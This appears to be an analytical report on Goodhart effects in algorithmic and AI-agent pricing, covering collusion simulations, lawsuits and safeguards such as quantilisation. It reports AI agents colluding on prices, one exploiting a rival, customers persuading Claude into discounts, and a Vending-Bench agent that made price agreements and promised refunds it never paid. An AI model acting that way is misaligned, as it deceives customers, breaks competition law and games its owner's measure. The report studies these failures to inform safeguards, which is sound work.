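Another type of agent saw every past price, including its rival's, and chose a new price each period. Bichler and colleagues tested it against a program that raised its price one step after any sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From the third period the agent charged the same price as the program, so both sellers made sales and the program kept raising its price. Both reached the maximum price in period 21 and stayed there, which benefited both sellers.

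The same type of agent was itself easy to exploit. One opponent used the agent's visible prices to calculate what each of its own possible prices would have earned. It stayed one or two steps below the agent's high price and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 periods. The agent abandoned its high price only after about 200 periods.

Two runs used the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, one with reasoning and one without. Without reasoning, two agents charged the maximum price almost all the time and shared the profit equally. With reasoning, prices stayed near the maximum, but one agent took 96 per cent of the profit. This fits the guess that capability leads to more exploitation. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the setting that controls randomness may also have changed.

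Differences in ability between agents don't always weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model settled on a high price and the smaller one followed. Prices ended 21 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 22 per cent for two equal agents. Other differences lowered the increase more, to 10 per cent when one agent was instructed to pursue only immediate profit and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its competitor's past prices.

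The seller that leads prices upwards may not profit the most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents started and settled at the highest prices, while Claude and DeepSeek agents charged a little less and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time. But markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents achieved an average profit gain of 92 per cent, so the Gemini sellers probably still earned more than they would have under competition, and their owners would have little reason to switch the agents off.

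### Agents that customers can persuade

Real customers, unlike these simulated ones, can talk to the agent. In Project Vend, reported in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude set prices in a small real shop, and customers talked it into discounts. This is an adversarial failure, because the customers had learned that the agent responded to persuasion.

Such discounts can be expensive. If the lunchbox shop from the first example sells at $12 and gives a persuasive customer 25 per cent off, its profit on that sale falls from $8 to $5. It would need to sell 60 per cent more lunchboxes at the lower price to make the same profit, and a discount for a customer who was going to buy anyway adds no sales.

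The agent's ability to understand language gave customers a new input to manipulate, one that a conventional pricing program doesn't have. More capable models may be better at refusing, and a result from 2025 is a poor guide to how often customers can manipulate the models of late 2026. But customers can also use AI agents to bargain for them, so any improvement in the seller's agent may not last.

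### Agents that exploit their owner's measure

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on business tasks, observed the opposite problem in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. In Vending-Bench, its simulated vending-machine business, the agent was told to maximise profit. It made price agreements with competitors and promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. Nobody had tricked the agent, but it had raised profit in ways that a real owner would probably not want.

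The unpaid refunds fit the causal variant best. Businesses with satisfied customers usually have more money in the bank, but withholding a $3 refund adds $3 to the balance without satisfying anyone. If the lost customer would have brought in another $10 of profit over the next two years, the owner loses $7 overall. An instruction that counts only this year's balance leaves out most of that loss.

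The price agreements look like extremal Goodhart effects, as do Airbnb's alleged price increases after the Los Angeles fires, because the penalties for crossing a legal boundary can exceed the profit. Blaming the software would probably not excuse an owner. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

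Both failures would be adversarial if the agent counted as a separate party, like the hotel manager whose bonus, based on room rates, could produce a cobra effect. But the manager already had other aims, such as earning money, whereas the vending agent's instruction is enough to explain its conduct. It seems simpler to treat the agent as the owner's own optimiser and keep the causal and extremal labels.

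An agent that tampered with the measurement itself, for example by recording sales that never happened, would be stronger evidence for the adversarial label. The Vending-Bench agent misled customers, but the money in its balance was real. Its behaviour goes beyond what the 2022 models could do but falls short of the deliberate manipulation of a proxy described in the 2022 paper.

Greater capability probably makes this problem worse in one respect, because a strong agent with a badly chosen measure is more likely to find a price agreement that a weak one may never think of. The strong agent may also be better at understanding that the owner wouldn't approve. Whether it then holds back depends on how it weighs the instruction against that understanding, which is separate from its skill at setting prices.

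### How closely simulated markets resemble real ones

In most of these experiments, the profit figure that the agent sees is also the researcher's measure of success, which limits what they can show about Goodhart effects. Customers in these markets don't remember unfair prices, cancel subscriptions or sue, so the boycott that Anderson and Simester measured can't occur.

The markets are simple in other ways too. Frick lists identical firms, demand without random changes, constant costs, no limits on capacity and no firms entering or leaving. Adding sellers can also lower prices. Keppo and colleagues found prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But in Lee's markets, four Claude agents kept prices about 44 per cent above the competitive level, so the number of sellers alone doesn't predict the outcome.

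How a firm sets up its agent also matters. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw the full price history kept prices near the monopoly level in a two-seller market like Calvano's. Hiding the competitor's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the price increase. With both changes, and with agents setting a range of prices every 50 periods instead of one price each period, the increase fell to 13 per cent of the monopoly increase. A test of a model under one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under another. None of these pricing experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

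Simulations may also understate the danger, because most of them let agents communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite the Vending-Bench result as a reason to expect stronger effects in real markets, where agents can send messages.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found that average margins rose by almost a third after neighbouring competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one had. Frick regards this as evidence of algorithmic collusion. Spann and colleagues were more sceptical about collusion in real markets, and the 71 pricing managers whose answers they analysed expected algorithms to increase price competition. The managers' expectation is weak reassurance, since the simulated programs colluded without anyone intending it.

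The timing of the German increases doesn't match the simulations well either. Margins took a couple of years to rise, and prices changed about once an hour. At that pace, Q-learning would have needed more than a century and Frick's algorithm nearly six years. The language models reached high prices within 300 periods, which would be less than two weeks. The stations' software may have learned in some other way, or started with more knowledge of the market than the simulated programs had.

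## How well the documented failures sort into four types

The labels in this table are again interpretations, and the fifth column gives the main reason to doubt each one.

| Case | Proxy | Likely goal | Best-fitting variant | Rival reading | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber fares during three attacks | Fare revenue | Lasting profit | Extremal | No failure, if the fares brought more cars | Good on fares and refunds, none on lost customers |
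| Airbnb prices after the Los Angeles fires | Booking income | Lawful profit | Extremal | Hosts raised the prices themselves | Allegation, not yet tried |
| The Langham hotel's rates | Room revenue | Lawful profit | Extremal | Software fault | Settlement that leaves the cause unclear |
| The $23.7 million book | The other seller's price | Profit from a sale | None | Causal | Good on prices, weak on the sellers' reasons |
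| Zillow Offers | Predicted resale price, number of homes bought | Lasting profit | Extremal and causal | Regressional | Good on losses, weak on causes |
| Inflated gains in online tests | Measured gain | True gain | Regressional | No failure, since the best-looking option is still the best choice | Mathematical proof and companies' own accounts |
| Airline seats held for full-fare passengers | Recorded full-fare sales | Total revenue | Causal | Wrong model of customers | Proof and simulation, no figures from airlines |
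| Price cuts that recent buyers notice | Revenue from the item | Lasting profit | Causal | Badly chosen proxy | Randomised experiment with 28 months of data |
| StubHub's late fees | Ten-day revenue | Lasting, lawful profit | None so far | Causal | Strong on revenue, weak on later demand |
| Drivers' switch-offs | Drivers online | Enough cars, at a lasting profit | Adversarial | Causal | Drivers' own accounts and suggestive price data |
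| Discounts from Anthropic's AI shopkeeper | Unclear | Profit | Adversarial | Weak bargaining | One small trial |
| Unpaid refunds in Vending-Bench | Bank balance | Lasting, lawful profit | Causal | Adversarial | Simulation |
| AI sellers stuck at 3.00 | Other sellers' prices | Profit | None | Extremal | Simulation, 4 of 20 runs |
| Simulated collusion | Long-run profit | Lawful profit | None, unless it breaks the law | Extremal | Many simulations, little field evidence |

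Nine of the 14 cases are given a single label, though each of the nine has a plausible alternative interpretation. The evidence is strong on both the loss and its cause in only two of the nine. These are the inflated test results, where the bias follows from arithmetic, and the retailer's experiment on recent buyers. The best-known cases, such as Uber's fares, have good documentation of the prices but not of the causes.

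### Cases with several causes, or none of the four

A company can lose money through several types of Goodhart effect at once, as Zillow probably did. The share of the loss attributed to each type can then depend on the order in which the shares are calculated.

Three homes from the earlier example are each worth $300,000, and their owners will accept $291,000 or more. A firm that values all three correctly and offers $9,000 less than each valuation gains $27,000. Suppose instead that the firm makes two mistakes. It values one home $15,000 too low and another $15,000 too high, and its managers add $18,000 to every offer.

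| | No overlays | Overlays of $18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct valuations | +$27,000 | −$27,000 |
| Noisy valuations | +$3,000 | −$27,000 |

The two mistakes together cost $54,000. If the noise is counted first, it accounts for $24,000 of that, or 44 per cent, but if the overlays are counted first, the noise accounts for nothing. Both orders are valid, so the regressional share of the loss has no single value. Asking which correction would have prevented the loss is more useful. Removing the overlays would have left a profit of $3,000, while perfect valuations would have changed nothing. A mixed case can therefore keep all its labels, as long as the analyst works out which correction would have helped.

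The $23.7 million book and the AI sellers stuck at 3.00 are outside the taxonomy because no search for a better result pushed those prices up.

The lunchbox shop that maximised revenue instead of profit chose a bad proxy, which may not count as a Goodhart effect at all. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, optimisation has to break a relation between the proxy and the goal that held before. Anyone who knew what the lunchboxes cost could have worked out beforehand that raising the price from $10 to $12 would lower revenue and raise profit. Optimisation broke no earlier relation here, so the revenue target looks like an ordinary mistake.

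The retailer's price cuts are harder to classify. They count as a causal Goodhart effect if revenue from an item and customers' loyalty used to rise together, and as a badly chosen proxy if they never did. Anderson and Simester measured the boycott, not whether revenue and loyalty had previously risen together, so the alternative classification in the table remains possible.

### Would two people sort them the same way?

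No study seems to have tested whether people agree when they sort pricing failures, or any other Goodhart effects, into the four variants. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested sorting known examples as a first step. One source of examples is a spreadsheet by Victoria Krakovna, mentioned in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), which lists dozens of cases in which an AI system gamed its reward. But to test agreement, at least two people would have to sort the same cases separately.

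The closest thing is *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, whose author kept changing their mind about how to classify one example. In it, people use agreement as a proxy for good reasoning, but others agree more with powerful people, which inflates the proxy. The author first called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional and finally adversarial again. It was hard to classify because some people agree with the boss to gain something, while others just give way. The author also felt that many of the causal examples could be regressional, but wasn't sure why.

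A commenter on that post proposed a clearer rule, in which a regressional proxy fails as soon as someone optimises it, while an extremal one works for a while first. This contradicts Manheim and Garrabrant's model, so at least one careful reader had learned a different definition. The shop that picks the best of ten prices earns 103 instead of 100, so its regressional proxy still helps.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

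kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two people agreed on nine of the 14 cases above, and chance alone would produce agreement on a quarter of them, their kappa would be about 0.52.

Results vary across studies of other classifications. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures in the measurement of AI systems, reports a test in which an engineer at Meta received only the written definitions and put all 20 incidents in the same classes as the author. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (21 per cent here), was 1. In two ambiguous incidents, an AI system had made up legal advice or citations, and the engineer and the author both classified the incident by its consequence, legal liability, rather than its mechanism.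 The test used only one outside annotator, who had also written work that the paper cites.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports much less agreement about mechanisms. Its judges agreed fairly well on whether an AI system's memory failure was of a general type called drift, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.09 for which mechanism had caused the drift. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most cases belong to one class. The paper concludes that researchers should build the mechanism into the test instead of inferring it afterwards.

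The four Goodhart variants are also mechanisms, so the second result is probably the better guide to how well pricing cases would sort into them. A researcher could apply the same remedy by planting a known fault in a simulated shop and asking people to identify it from the sales records.

### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional variant is Goodhart's law at all. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but seven-foot players are still better on average than players who are six foot three, and selecting players by height doesn't make height a worse measure. The same is true of the ten prices, where the highest score was inflated but still pointed to the best choice.

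A later definition, in Mateusz's *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, would also exclude that shop. The definition requires both a disappointing result and the realisation that a different action would have been better, but the shop would pick the same price again.

The objection is convincing when errors have a thin tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect of normally distributed errors a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors had a heavier tail than the goal, height in the basketball example would have become a bad measure. Noise can also do serious harm when the people on the other side choose which errors to accept, as happened with Zillow. The regressional label therefore covers both mild disappointments and ruinous losses, and a seller needs to know which it faces.

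The same post originally called the adversarial class too broad to be useful. Its author later accepted the class but still wanted to divide it further. The class is broad because, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, an adversary can use any of the other variants. For example, drivers who go offline manipulate a measurement, while homeowners who accept only generous offers exploit noise.

The label also depends on who counts as the principal. In a footnote to their example of a teacher who changes grades, Manheim and Garrabrant say that they treat the teacher as the regulator, and that the case would be different if the teacher were acting as an agent. If Zillow's managers are the principal, overpaying to raise the number of homes bought is a causal Goodhart effect. The same overpayment is adversarial if the shareholders are the principal, because the managers are then agents gaming a target.

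Manheim largely concedes the overlap in his reply to the post. He writes that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent kinds, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He also says the joint paper described the adversarial variant as less clear than the others. He left that variant out of a follow-up, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, though he called it arguably more important.

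His reply suggests using two labels, one for how the proxy failed and one for whether another party caused the failure. The switch-offs would then be both causal and adversarial, and the table would no longer need a rival reading. Poor coordination also describes the two booksellers better than any of the four variants, although their rules still did not maximise anything.

A third complaint is that some of the classes are defined in terms of statistics and another in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the classes don't overlap or that they cover everything. The post's author has more or less accepted this as the best anyone can do. Mateusz tries to do better with a typology, based on ideas from a colleague named Justin, that describes every failure as a mistaken belief about causes. The mistake can be about which things affect which (structure), by how much (function), or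 how chance enters (randomness).

In this scheme, the hotel that raised its prices on quiet nights made an error of structure, and the seller who knew demand only near 40 made an error of function. But the new vocabulary changes how some cases are classified. Mateusz redefines the regressional variant as an action that affects the measure directly, not only through the goal. Withholding refunds raises the bank balance directly, so the Vending-Bench case would change from causal to regressional. A single vocabulary makes the classes more consistent with one another, but some labels then differ from the original ones.

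Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the variants are worth defining separately even though they often occur together. The pricing cases partly support this. No single label fitted Zillow's failure, but the definitions led to useful questions about it, such as what had happened to the homes whose owners refused Zillow's offers.

### Perhaps the firm got what it wanted

This classification assumes that something went wrong for the firm. In *Battling an Army of Price-Setters*, a review of Lindsay Owens's book *Gouged*, the economist Hal Singer (2026) rejects that assumption for much of modern pricing. He argues that executives deliberately used the recent inflation, personalised prices and outside pricing consultants to increase profits.

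This is a serious challenge to the taxonomy, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by the goal that "the optimizer intends". If a firm wants more profit and its program delivers it, the proxy has worked. The program may harm customers badly, but calling that harm a malfunction would be inaccurate and might excuse the people who chose it. Some sellers have used pricing programs in this way. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) mentions online poster retailers in the UK that used simple algorithms to coordinate their Amazon prices as part of a cartel.

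RealPage's rent software is the largest disputed case. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude to raise rents. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements with the renters, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The settling defendants agreed to change their business practices but deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

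RealPage has also settled with the US Department of Justice, but a group of states is continuing its own case. The states told a North Carolina court that the federal deal doesn't resolve their claims (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). One landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). Two other landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

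If the renters' account is true, the software worked as intended and landlords collected higher rents. The allegations against Kalibrate, a British company whose software helps petrol stations set prices, are more explicit about intent. On 22 June 2026, California residents filed a proposed class action against Kalibrate and 14 petrol station chains. The suit relies partly on Assembly Bill 325, a state law against using pricing software to restrict trade, according to The News International's *California lawsuit accuses gas stations of using AI to fix fuel prices* (2026).

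The suit alleges that Kalibrate discourages stations from undercutting competitors and offers a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices together. It cites research that found average increases of about 6 cents a gallon from such software, and up to 30 cents where many stations use it (ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026)). If the description of the tool is accurate, Kalibrate was selling it as a way to raise prices. No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet.

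The evidence on Instacart, the grocery-delivery company, is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Instacart and eight other firms, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set prices within 45 days of receiving the order. The commission is asking whether people pay different prices for the same thing because of their personal data or other factors. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, stresses that the inquiry is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

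Instacart's price tests, in which shoppers saw different prices for the same groceries, are also the least likely of the three to be a proxy failure. Suppose an app shows half its shoppers a price of $5.00 and the other half $5.50, and the second group buys 4 per cent less. Revenue from that group is 5.6 per cent higher, and the firm has learned what it wanted to know from the test. The extra 50 cents is a cost to the shoppers who paid it, not to the firm.

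### When the cost returns to the firm

Such a practice fails most obviously when its legal costs exceed its gains. Spread over the 85 months of rent it covers, the RealPage settlement comes to about $4.2 million a month. If the software had raised rents by $10 a month, the extra income from about 423,000 apartments would have covered the whole sum. That is fewer than 8,500 apartments for each of 50 owners, which seems low for companies among the largest in the country. The settlement would therefore have cancelled the gain only if the rent increase was very small. If there was no increase, as the landlords' denials may imply, the software brought them a large legal cost and no extra rent.

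This comparison leaves out legal fees, the state cases and whatever the landlords lose by changing their practices. It also assumes the landlords cared only about money and not about obeying the law, although a settlement without a ruling doesn't establish that anyone broke it.

Even a heavy penalty doesn't prove that a proxy failed. Suppose a pricing tool adds $1 million a year to profit for five years and carries a 30 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected gain is $2 million. A firm that worked this out and went ahead would end up $5 million worse off if penalized, but it would have taken that risk knowingly. If instead the program counted only the extra profit and nobody considered the penalty, the same loss would be a proxy failure. The two cases differ in what the managers knew, which can't be inferred from prices alone.

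Thomas and Uminsky describe a case outside pricing where the damage to the firm is clearer. Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, to measure long-term customer relationships. Under intense pressure to raise the number, employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. This damaged the trust of the customers whose loyalty the bank had meant to measure. The case resembles a cobra effect, since the employees were responding to a target the bank had set.

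A profitable price can also become a failure if it damages the firm's reputation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) notes that customers may think algorithmic pricing unethical, which can hurt the firm. The harm depends on how easily customers can go elsewhere. The retailer in Anderson and Simester's experiment lost sales because its customers could easily stop buying, and Instacart's shoppers can do the same. Drivers have less choice if nearly every station nearby has raised its price at once, as the Kalibrate suit alleges, and tenants have to move house. Customers are therefore least able to punish the practices that most weaken competition, so any cost to the firm comes mainly from the courts.

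## Whether each variant needs its own safeguard

If a single safeguard worked against all four variants, a firm could protect itself without working out which variant its losses fall under. The grid below shows how five safeguards from the earlier examples apply to each variant. The marks are interpretations, and most of them are based on arithmetic, game theory or simulation, not on results from real firms.

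| Safeguard | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage and fresh test data | Helps: mathematical proof, use at Meta | No effect, unless the tests cover the new conditions | No effect: new records repeat the old pattern | No effect: adversaries can wait until the test is over |
| Price caps and limits to the observed range | No effect: all ten candle prices were ordinary ones | Helps: worked example, reports from emergencies | No effect for the hotel: it already charged 150 on busy nights | Helps or harms, depending on demand: game theory |
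| Randomised price variation | No effect: winners of randomised tests are inflated too | No effect beyond the prices tried | Helps against price confounding, not against slow losses: simulations | Helps or harms: worked examples |
| Incentive-compatible rules | No effect, unless sellers choose among the errors | Unknown | No effect | Helps, one trick at a time: theory, recalculated trips |
| Human approval | No effect: an inflated forecast looks like a good one | Helps, but late: reports from London | Unknown | Unknown |

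Each of the first four safeguards clearly helps in only one column, a different one each time, which favours matching the safeguard to the variant. But this pattern is partly to be expected, because researchers devised several of these methods for the problem they solve. The cells where a safeguard does nothing or does harm are more informative, because they show what would happen if a failure were misdiagnosed.

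### When the diagnosis is wrong

New York's cap was a sensible response to emergencies because it kept fares within a familiar range. At an airport where drivers switch off their apps to create a shortage, a similar cap can fail to stop them or even encourage them. Schröder and colleagues suggest shared rides, which reduce the number of cars riders need, and better public transport, which makes riders more willing to refuse a high fare. Both make switching off riskier for drivers without limiting the fare in a real shortage, but a ride-hailing company can introduce only shared rides on its own.

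Uber could also deny the surge to drivers who have just gone offline, but that would be hard to reconcile with its promise that drivers can go offline at any time without penalty. The company at least has the records to tell whether a shortage was real. If many drivers went offline just before the fare rose and returned just after, the shortage was probably false.

A cap can also change the behaviour of the people it restrains. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, repeats Steven Shorrock's observation that when regulators limited the hours airline crews could work, airlines began to schedule them as close to the limit as possible. Similarly, a hotel that would have raised its prices by 4 per cent in an emergency might raise them by close to 10 per cent if that were the limit. This is only an analogy, but a firm could check it by counting how many of its prices are exactly at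 the limit.

Treating a causal problem as noise leads to a different mistake. In the earlier hotel example, each extra unit of price appeared from the records to fill 0.8 more rooms, when the true effect was a loss of 0.5 rooms. Shrinking the estimate by a tenth gives +0.72, and no amount of shrinkage towards zero will make it negative. Shrinking it towards the average of other hotels would help only if their records were free of the same bias, which is unlikely.

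Random price changes would correct that estimate, but they cost money, and customers can take advantage of them. Suppose a shop's daily demand is 100 minus the price, and it tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to charge 48 or 52. Normally it sells 52 units at the low price and 48 at the high one, which gives the correct slope of −1. Now suppose that whenever the price is high, ten customers wait for a low-price day. The shop sells 62 at the low price and 38 at the high one, so the measured slope is −6. A program that uses this slope cuts the price to about 29, and daily revenue falls from 2,500 to about 2,070.

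These customers have learned that the price will probably come down, and they need not mean any harm by waiting. The shop could make waiting pointless by varying prices between towns instead of between days, but customers who compared prices might then complain that others had paid less.

### Secrecy and audit

Secrecy did little to stop Uber's drivers from gaming surge pricing, and Manheim notes in his paper on metrics that secrecy can make a system seem unfair. A secret pricing rule is also harder for auditors and the firm's own managers to check.

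The law increasingly limits secrecy too. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) presents the proposal as part of increasing scrutiny of the practice. According to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026), the commission said it could not ban personalised pricing under its current powers but would act against companies that failed to meet its disclosure requirements.

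A firm may be able to prove that it follows a rule without publishing every detail. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each delegate to an AI agent, and distinguishes two things the seller could prove. The seller could prove that its data suggest the buyer values the product highly, which can make a high price look legitimate. It could also prove that its agent followed a restrained pricing rule, which can stop the agent from taking more than it should. An auditor checking whether an agent obeys its limits needs the second proof.

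Xie also finds that sellers may invest too little in such proof, because part of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer have to inspect every offer. The results come from a mathematical model, so they don't show that such proof would work in a real market.

Randomisation is a compromise between transparency and secrecy. If the heater shop checks its rival's price at a random minute each day, it can publish that rule for auditors and keep only the minute secret.

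### Optimising less hard

Some would say these distinctions are unnecessary because all four variants become more dangerous as optimisation gets stronger, so a firm could just optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor's quantilisation is a precise version of this idea. A program ranks a trusted set of actions by its proxy and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 10 per cent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the guarantee in *New paper* (2015). Even if the proxy leaves out some cost, a program that picks from the top 10 per cent will incur, on average, at most ten times as much of that cost as one that picks from the whole trusted set.

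Suppose a hotel manager lists 100 pricing plans that she has used or would be happy to use. A program predicts the daily profit from each plan but leaves out harm such as lost goodwill. She knows from past accounts that this hidden harm averages $2 a day per plan, or $200 a day in total, but she doesn't know which plans cause it. In the worst case, the plans with the highest predicted profits cause all of it.

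| The program picks at random from | Average predicted profit | Highest possible average harm | Guaranteed average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 plans | $100 | $2 | $98 |
| The top 50 | $118 | $4 | $114 |
| The top 10 | $140 | $20 | $120 |
| The best plan only | $156 | $200 | −$44 |

Demski and Garrabrant write the limit on harm as c ÷ f, where c is the average harm in the trusted set and f is the share of that set from which the program picks. With c at $2 and f at 0.1, the limit is $20. The formula holds because the program is at most ten times as likely to pick any given plan as a random draw from the whole trusted set would be. If one plan did $200 of damage, the program would choose it at most one day in ten, while a program that always took the best-looking plan might choose it every day.

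The main attraction of a quantilizer is that the manager doesn't need to know what is wrong with the proxy. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the method makes most sense when people can easily name a safe way of acting but know nothing about the hidden costs except that they are never negative. Taylor proved that no other method gives a better guarantee in that situation.

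Quantilisation also does well in examples of three of the variants. The seller whose competitor charges 45 would never charge the disastrous price of 50 if its trusted prices ran from 38 to 42. The hotel would still believe that high prices attract guests, but if it were restricted to the prices of 95 to 105 that it normally charges on quiet nights, it would earn at least 4,987 instead of 5,000.

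The regressional case is more mixed, because picking at random from the top 10 per cent can lower or raise profit, depending on whether the test records are sound. In the earlier search through 10,000 prices, the average true profit was 100. If all the records are sound, choosing the price with the highest score earns 108.6, while a random pick from the top 10 per cent earns about 103.9. If one record in a thousand is corrupt, choosing the highest score earns only 100.0. The random pick still earns about 103.9, because only about ten of the 1,000 prices in the top 10 per cent have corrupt records.

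A shop that knew its records were the problem could do better by retesting the winner each week and moving on to the next if the new result was very different from the old one. After about ten weeks, it would reach a sound winner that earned 108.6. The general remedy therefore protects the shop from a problem it hasn't diagnosed, at a cost of about 4 per cent of its profit.

### Other ways to hold back

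A firm that wants to optimise less hard has to choose its method carefully. When developers train language models, they often subtract a penalty for straying from the model's usual behaviour, measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty works when the errors in the proxy are light-tailed and independent of the goal, but not when they are heavy-tailed.

Suppose a pricing program normally picks at random among a million combinations of price and discount, and one of them has a corrupt record that shows a profit of 1,000,000. If the program chooses that combination 1 per cent of the time, its average predicted profit rises by about 10,000. Its KL divergence from its usual behaviour is only 0.08, compared with 2.3 for a program that picks at random from the top 10 per cent. By this measure it has hardly changed, yet it now chooses the corrupt combination 10,000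 times as often as before. Quantilising over the top 10 per cent would limit the increase to ten times.

A firm also has to decide when its algorithm is optimizing a proxy too hard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the distance between a proxy and a goal as an angle, which is zero only if the two rank every possible policy in the same order. The angle is useful in an experiment where the researcher has written down both. A firm that could calculate it for its own pricing would already have its true goal in a usable form and wouldn't need the proxy.

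### Where the guarantee runs out

The $20 limit in the hotel example depends on the manager's figure of $2 and on her list of plans being reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted set comes from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also warn that it is tempting to keep reducing the share f, because doing so seems to improve results until, perhaps suddenly, it stops helping.

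Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee is strong only if the proxy overestimates how well an action will do. In pricing it can also underestimate, as when a low price wins a customer who returns for years. Suppose each plan in the hotel's list can have a hidden benefit of up to $10 a day. The 90 lower-ranked plans could then have $900 of hidden benefits in total, so the harm in the top ten could total $1,100 while the average for the whole list stayed at $2. The highest possible average harm in the top ten would rise from $20 to $110, and the guaranteed profit would fall from $120 to $30. Picking from all 100 plans would still guarantee $98.

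If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds. According to Carey, the safest choice is then to copy past behaviour or, if the possible harm has a known limit, to optimise fully. An intermediate strategy has the weaker guarantee.

He also tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a program received points for leaning forward when the aim was to walk. Programs trained to maximise the score did badly at the real aim in all three tasks, and quantilisation did better. But it clearly beat simple imitation of human players in only one task, when it copied the top 1 per cent of their attempts. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory predicted a good result. None of the tasks involved prices, but the comparison with imitation is relevant to a firm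 that might do just as well by copying its best manager.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If managers choose a price from the top tenth of their range one day in ten, at random, they will do so three days in a row in about one of every thousand three-day periods. A program that picks from that tenth charges such a price every day. If three high prices in a row drive regular customers away, the program makes that harm a thousand times as likely, rather than ten times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by applying the method to whole sequences of decisions, and finds that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. It uses a standard model in which the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of leading to each outcome.

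That assumption fails when rivals and customers learn. The heater shop might restrict its program to whole-dollar prices between $90 and $110, where prices have worked well. After its rival briefly shows a price of $140 at midnight, the program ranks $109 and $110 highest and picks one of them. The rival charges $108 and takes every sale. The program stayed within the trusted range and followed the rule, but the average harm in that range was measured when the rival wasn't exploiting it, so a limit calculated from that average is no longer reliable.

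Optimising less hard is therefore a good default where the main danger is the firm's own error, but it is a poor substitute for a better rule when someone else gains from the error. Capable AI raises the stakes fastest in the second case, because sellers' rivals and customers can use AI agents too. In October 2026, four British regulators set out how existing law applies to people's personal AI agents, in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

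### What to fix before an agent sets prices

A firm remains responsible for its prices when it uses an AI agent. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says that firms answer for an agent as they would for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) reports that the CMA has identified four categories of collusion risk from algorithms and AI. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thinks training agents to respect competition law may reduce this risk but not remove it.

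Suppose a hotel group lets a capable agent set prices for 1,000 types of room. The group should first choose the measures it will judge the agent by, including how many guests return within a year. It should also set the legal limits, a trusted price range for each type of night, the data the agent may use and a budget for experiments. Xie gives similar examples of what a seller might specify, such as a limit on discounts or a ban on using certain data. Xie also mentions revenue targets, which would bring back the original problem if they were the only instruction.

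Within those limits, the agent can choose prices, time its changes and run small random tests. It shouldn't be free to withhold refunds, discuss prices with competitors or change the records the group uses to judge it, because each would let it improve its score without serving the group.

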